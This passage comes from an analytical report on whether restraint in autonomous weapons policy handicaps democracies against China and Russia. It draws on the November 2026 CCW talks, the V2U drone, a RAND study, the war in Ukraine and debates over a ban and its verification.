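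The texts fit a mixture of the two. The five features describe a machine that nobody can stop and that keeps changing, and the Chinese leadership probably does not want to own one. China would lose nothing by banning it. Rules based on the early worries about civilians and proportionality would have restricted useful weapons, and the narrow definition leaves those worries out. China has also been cautious about commitments outside the CCW. Neither China nor the United States joined a recent declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

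### Restraint inside the Chinese military

China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy, so China's obligation is firmer on paper. But Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that China reveals very little about how it carries out these reviews, and that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese lawyers have ever stopped or changed a weapon.

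China, Russia and the United States also took part in the UN Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on guiding principles in 2018. Under these principles, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal (*Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). The principles are not legally binding, but they commit all three governments to the same general language.

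Communist Party control may limit China's military use of AI more than law does. Robert Work predicted that regimes that distrust their own people would gravitate toward automated weapons, but Kania expects that distrust to have the opposite effect. The Chinese military prizes centralized command and hesitates to give even human officers much freedom, so it has reason to be wary of giving freedom to machines. The Party also expects the military, as its armed wing, to be politically reliable, and software is not always politically reliable. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

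In 2018, Kania also thought that the technology was too brittle for fully autonomous weapons to offer an advantage, but the software has improved a great deal since. The point about the party's wish for control holds up better, though it restricts China less than it may seem to. The Chinese military appeared less troubled than others by having a human supervise a weapon instead of directly controlling it. A supervised swarm could satisfy the party and still be autonomous by the American definition.

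Chinese statements about ethics are the weakest evidence of restraint. China's 2022 paper asks countries to train the people who develop and use these weapons, restrain their own research, and observe national or regional ethical norms. It does not say what China's norms are or who enforces them.

Political restraint matters to the handicap argument as much as ethical restraint does. If a Chinese officer has to wait for a political superior before releasing a swarm, the delay does as much harm as one caused by a lawyer. Kania's prediction therefore casts doubt on the second premise, though it remains a prediction. There is no documented case of the party holding back a Chinese weapon for this reason, or of the senior review delaying an American program.

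### Russia's position and the V2U

Russia has been more open about wanting no new rules. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the CCW's review conference, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce harm. The delegate also said that human control was important for obeying the law, but that states should decide what form it takes.

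Like the United States, Russia thinks that existing law covers autonomous weapons and wants each state to work out its own controls. But the United States has published detailed controls, whereas Russia's statement described none.

Bondar and Mande describe the V2U, a Russian attack drone used in Ukraine, as nearly autonomous and free of Western limits. They make claims about both what the drone can do and why Russia has it.

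Ukraine's military intelligence agency supported the first claim in June 2025, when it published a technical breakdown of the V2U and reported that the drone can search for and select targets on its own. The agency found a Chinese-made minicomputer in the drone with an AI module from Nvidia, the American chipmaker. Such hardware can run image-recognition software without a radio link. But investigators can't tell from recovered parts how often the drone attacks a target that no person chose, or how often it picks the wrong one. The agency also wants stricter sanctions on foreign components, so it has an incentive to emphasize how capable they make Russian weapons.

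The second claim has less support. Russia would have a military reason to build such a drone even if it had a rulebook like the Pentagon's, because jamming cuts the link between an operator and an ordinary drone. American policy would have required the senior review for the V2U but not banned it. The V2U shows that Russia will field such a weapon during a war, perhaps with less testing than the Pentagon would require, but we can't tell from it how much time Russia saved by having no comparable review.

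The lack of limits has not led to mass use of drones that can strike independently so far. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists who want a ban say these drones have appeared only in select instances and have not been widely rolled out.

### The November 2026 decision

The United States, China and Russia had all accepted the same expert report before the November 2026 review conference. A CCW expert group agreed on the report on September 4, after three years of work. It sets out elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement for control and human judgment. At the United Nations meeting the following week, the American delegate praised the result and asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China said only that it supported developing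 rules and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

China had already split from the United States and Russia in votes at the UN General Assembly. In November 2025, according to Mako's Lieber Institute article, 156 states backed a resolution urging progress toward an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against it, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

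Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding treaty and finish within a year. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied a treaty. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions"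 was gone.

On November 21, governments agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years. They left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Some diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had filibustered in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. But the Americans were in no hurry and had proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Løvold thinks both delegations got what they wanted.

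China was on the other side, at least publicly. Bot Mutiny lists it with Iran, Ukraine and many European states as having expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. The American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but the United States still would not agree to a binding treaty.

Other democracies' positions were mixed too. The same summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a nonbinding agreement. Yet France and Germany had joined a group of 50 states in October that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In Geneva, the United States and Russia both resisted binding rules, while China said it was willing to accept them. This doesn't fit the handicap argument, which would predict that democracies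 ask for limits and autocracies refuse them. China took little risk, however, because it could expect the other two to object.

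## Whether restraint costs military advantage, and whether a treaty would bind only democracies

The third premise of the handicap argument is that the limits hurt a military more than they help it. Nobody has measured this directly. Doing so would require comparing two similar armies fighting the same enemy under different rules. The evidence comes from a weapon the Pentagon gave up, accidents that followed skipped tests, and the war in Ukraine.

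### What restraint can cost

In May 2016, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that made faster but worse decisions. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) treats this as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. If one navy lets its drones fire without waiting for people, a rival that still waits will lose some exchanges. Once both navies stop waiting, neither has an advantage, and both have less control over how a clash spreads or ends. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where fast trading algorithms have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when that happens, but no regulator can halt a war. A state that shows restraint alone can therefore put itself at a disadvantage, even if both sides would be better off showing restraint.

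Jamming is a more immediate reason to remove the operator. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Most such drones become useless if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio link. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that there is no good way to send a swarm against enemy radars under jamming without autonomous weapons.

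Requiring a person to approve each strike would rule out that attack and some older weapons. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions that each search for an armored vehicle. Work calculates that approving them individually would take 40 operators, who would have only seconds to decide, and warns that commanders might turn to less precise weapons. But current policy, Directive 3000.09, has no such requirement, so only stricter proposals would have these disadvantages.

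Bondar and Mande also think Russia gains by learning from every engagement. They are inconsistent about Russia's progress, writing in one place that it already fields fully autonomous systems and in another that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy. But even partly autonomous drones produce useful data. Russia gets that data because it is fighting a long drone war, and the United States would not be fighting one even if it dropped all its rules.

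The clearest case of the US military giving up a weapon out of caution is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. According to Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), the weapon passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought it was too likely to attack something it shouldn't, especially on long or wide searches. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam.

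The United States did lose a capability through caution in that case. The decision came before the 2012 directive, so the senior review played no part in it. The possible victims also included American and allied troops, so a commander with no interest in ethics might have made the same choice.

### What testing and trust are worth

Scharre's main worry is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field AI before it works because they fear that a rival will field it first. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a crewed military aircraft. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The Osprey is only an analogy for AI, but Scharre also mentions fatal friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an automated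 air-defense system.

The same article disputes the idea that a military must choose between speed and safety. The Pentagon cut corners on testing the F-35 fighter, putting it into production before its first test flight, yet the plane still took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment.

Scharre concedes that Russia and China care less about ethics, safety and law, and that rigorous testing may take longer at first. But Scharre thinks weapons that reliably do what people intend are "a strength in the long run". This is plausible, since commanders may never use a weapon they distrust. But it depends on good tests, because poor ones still cause delay and add little reliability. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

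Scharre's emphasis has changed. In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre wrote that the real danger for each country was rushing to deploy unsafe AI rather than falling behind. By June 2026, after a war in which American forces made more than 13,000 strikes on Iran without achieving their objectives, Scharre was warning in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that competitors who adapt faster could eclipse the Pentagon. These positions are compatible because a military can start using drones and AI much sooner without skipping the tests. Scharre had already written in 2021 that the main risk lay in taking shortcuts on safety rather than in when adoption begins.

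Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* names four sources of national advantage in AI: data, computing power, talent and institutions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said the United States led in computing power and potentially in talent, while data and institutions were roughly even. Scharre also estimated that the American military was at least five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. By that estimate, a six-month senior review would account for at most a tenth of the lag.

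Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race because the Pentagon spent only about $5 billion a year on AI research and development, or 0.7 percent of its budget. That argument is now out of date. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, according to CSIS. If fear of a race leads to shortcuts, the pressure to take them is now much greater.

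Stronger alliances are the least documented benefit of restraint. Senator Gallego warned that allies might close their bases to American forces if safeguards weakened, but no ally is known to have done so over autonomous weapons.

### The RAND study

The US Air Force paid for a study of almost exactly this question by RAND, a policy research organization. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) asked whether ethical or cultural limits gave China, Russia or the United States weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Between October 2017 and September 2018, they interviewed 29 experts, reviewed Chinese and Russian writing on military AI, and surveyed about 2,500 Americans online. They also read classified sources to avoid mistakes about foreign programs, but included nothing classified in the report.

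In their final chapter, they wrote that they "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses" in any of the three countries. They thought China might be more willing to try risky or unethical applications and Russia might use AI more recklessly. But they also thought both governments worried about weapons that malfunction, get hacked or escalate a crisis, perhaps more than some other governments did, because both prize central control. Like Scharre, they warned of a race to the bottom.

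This is modest evidence against the handicap argument. Interviews and documents may not reveal a weakness that a war game or a battle would expose, and the researchers said only that their finding held "at this time". They finished before the Pentagon adopted its AI ethical principles and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More recent work by Scharre and CSIS draws on that war but doesn't revisit RAND's question.

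The survey asked whether it would be ethical for the US military to use autonomous weapons in various situations.

| Situation | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drones attack enemy combatants | About 45% | 33% |
| The enemy is winning a battle without autonomous weapons | 40% | 36% |
| The enemy is winning a battle with autonomous weapons | 67% | 13% |

In a survey by Morgan and colleagues, the enemy's use of autonomous weapons raised support for using them by 27 percentage points. The paper also concluded that people accept these weapons more readily when their side is losing, but its figures are weak evidence for this, because support was slightly higher in the question that did not mention losing.

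If American leaders think the same way, a rival that abandoned restraint could not count on the United States to keep its own for long. The researchers recommended keeping an operator in control of most weapons but matching an enemy that used full autonomy. Being willing to match an enemy makes restraint less of a handicap in a long war, though a military can't immediately do so with weapons it has never built or practiced with. The survey is also old and hypothetical, and its respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

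### Ukraine as a test case

Ukraine is a democracy that has adopted military AI and drones very quickly. According to CSIS, it fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Software that recognizes targets and helps drones navigate is already routine. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. Russian military theorists have called Delta a clear Ukrainian advantage, and Russia, an autocracy, is hurrying to build an equivalent.

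Ukraine is hard to compare with the United States, however. It is fighting for survival, so it has reason to accept failures that a peacetime military would not. It finds out within days whether a new drone works, and it had fewer old systems to connect. Its experience doesn't show how much American rules would handicap the United States in a war over Taiwan, where ships and long-range missiles would matter more than small drones.

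Comparing Ukraine with Russia is more informative, because both are fighting the same war. Both countries built their best software from what front-line units asked for. Russia had spent 20 years on a grand plan to link its forces, much like the Pentagon's, and has in effect shelved it for simpler tools that soldiers use. So an autocracy without published limits on autonomous weapons ran into the same organizational problem as the United States. The war seems to have done more than either political system to make the two armies adopt software faster.

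The V2U suggests that Russia may still be ahead in drones that choose their own targets. But Scharre said in December 2025 that people still remotely controlled most drones at the front. Ukraine also said in November 2026 that it supported or was open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons, which is hard to explain if its leaders think such limits mainly help Russia.

### The dispute over a ban

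Opponents of a treaty argue that democracies would obey it and autocracies would not. In 2019, Work argued against a ban, calling the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots unethical and "immoral", according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*. He said that activists would sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths to prevent a weapon that did not exist. He also said there was "absolutely no evidence" that a Western army would use a weapon that picked its own targets without supervision.

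These two claims seem to conflict, because if no Western army would use such a weapon, a ban on it would not weaken Western armies. Work answered that the proposed wording was too broad and would also ban software that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find targets more precisely.

In January 2021, Work said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). His paper for CNAS that April gave some evidence. In one analysis of operations in Afghanistan, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible, and people made most of those mistakes. Guided weapons now usually land within tens of feet of their target, whereas half the American bombs dropped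 on Germany in the Second World War missed by more than 3,300 feet.

The bombing figures show that machines are good at hitting targets that people have chosen, but they are little evidence of whether machines can choose targets well. The Afghan figures show only that people choose targets badly. Work's argument is a sound reason for research, and it would also justify a rule against fielding such weapons until tests confirm the hypothesis.

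Work was then vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, so his views and the commission's are not independent. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission opposed a global ban. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and lawful weapons, and it saw little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous ones. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, quotes the commission's prediction that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

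Mary Wareham replied that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". Wareham had already told Breaking Defense that only new international law, not national policies, could address the dangers. The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days supports this point by showing how easily a government can revise its own restraints. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic also argued that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and make it easier to start wars. They wanted a treaty to cover development and production as well as use.

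Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a narrower concern, that a terrorist group or a ruthless government could use large numbers of cheap drones to commit mass slaughter. The World Economic Forum (2022) published an estimate that a standard shipping container could hold a million weapons a few centimeters across. Russell told Breaking Defense that his objection does not apply to undersea weapons or fighter aircraft, and that Work should propose treaty language that allows the useful applications and prevents the weapons of mass destruction. He still favored a global ban because he doubted that major powers would accept low limits on the number of small weapons if the weapons stayed legal.

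### Definition

Work and Wareham disagree mainly about how much a person must decide. Work's 2021 principles allow a weapon to find and attack targets without further oversight once a person has begun a lawful attack within set limits. Wareham wants meaningful human control over the use of force itself. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could be acceptable under Work's standard if it were reliable enough, but it probably would not be under Wareham's.

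Governments take advantage of the ambiguity about what counts as an autonomous weapon. China's list of five features describes almost no real weapon. Russell told the UK Parliament that Britain could promise never to develop autonomous weapons only because it defined the term much more narrowly than other countries did. A treaty with definitions like these would ban almost nothing, so it would handicap nobody. A broad definition would restrain the states that obeyed it, which would make the commission's worry about cheating serious.

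Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic but suggests banning autonomous weapons that target people, while still allowing those that target tanks, ships and radars. He told 80,000 Hours that a soldier can climb out of a tank and run, but can't stop being a person. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also want to prohibit weapons that target people, along with other kinds of autonomous weapons. Such a ban would give up less military value than a total ban, but it would still give up some, because jamming in Ukraine also cuts the links of drones that hunt individual soldiers, which gives militaries a reason to make those drones autonomous.

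### Verification

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval. Morgan and colleagues note that switching a weapon to a fully autonomous mode is typically easy. A country could show inspectors a compliant drone and change its settings the next day. In 2021, the commission called arms control for these weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and wanted the government to develop ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

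Russell spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He worries most about the number of weapons, which may be easier to check than their software. The World Economic Forum article points to existing controls on uranium and industrial chemicals as models for keeping civilian products out of mass-produced weapons. Such controls might stop a terrorist group from building a million small drones, but they would do much less to stop a large state that makes its own chips and drones.

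### Reciprocity and the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a useful precedent because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a major biological weapons program, the kind of cheating the commission expects from Russia and China. *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the violation did limited harm to other members' security. The major powers had been willing to give up biological weapons because they considered their nuclear weapons more effective for the same purpose.

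By this reasoning, a country can safely join a ban that others might break if it has another way to do what the banned weapon does. Militaries can usually attack individual soldiers by other means, so a rival that cheated on Scharre's narrower ban would gain relatively little. But they have no equally good substitute for a swarm that attacks radars under jamming, so cheating on a ban that covered such swarms could decide a battle.

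Treaties also bind only the states that join them. As long as the United States and Russia both refuse, as they did in Geneva in November 2026, no new treaty can legally bind one and not the other. The risk is to other democracies, which might join and be bound when Russia is not. NSCAI warned that joining could make it harder for an ally to fight alongside American forces.

A treaty can also influence countries that don't join it. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic say the 2008 ban on cluster munitions affected American conduct even though the United States never joined. By 2021, the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since countries adopted the treaty. The groups offer this as a reason to negotiate. Supporters of the handicap argument could fairly see it as a warning, because such public pressure may work better on the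 United States than on Russia.

The commission was inconsistent in its skepticism. It wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though it admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge. It thought the pledge could still be stabilizing, because countries would have less incentive to build risky automated launch systems if they were confident that others were not doing so. Scharre makes a similar case for an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other in peacetime, modeled on the Cold War deal between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. China and Russia would have their own reasons to comply, since a war started accidentally by one of their drones would endanger them as much as anyone else.
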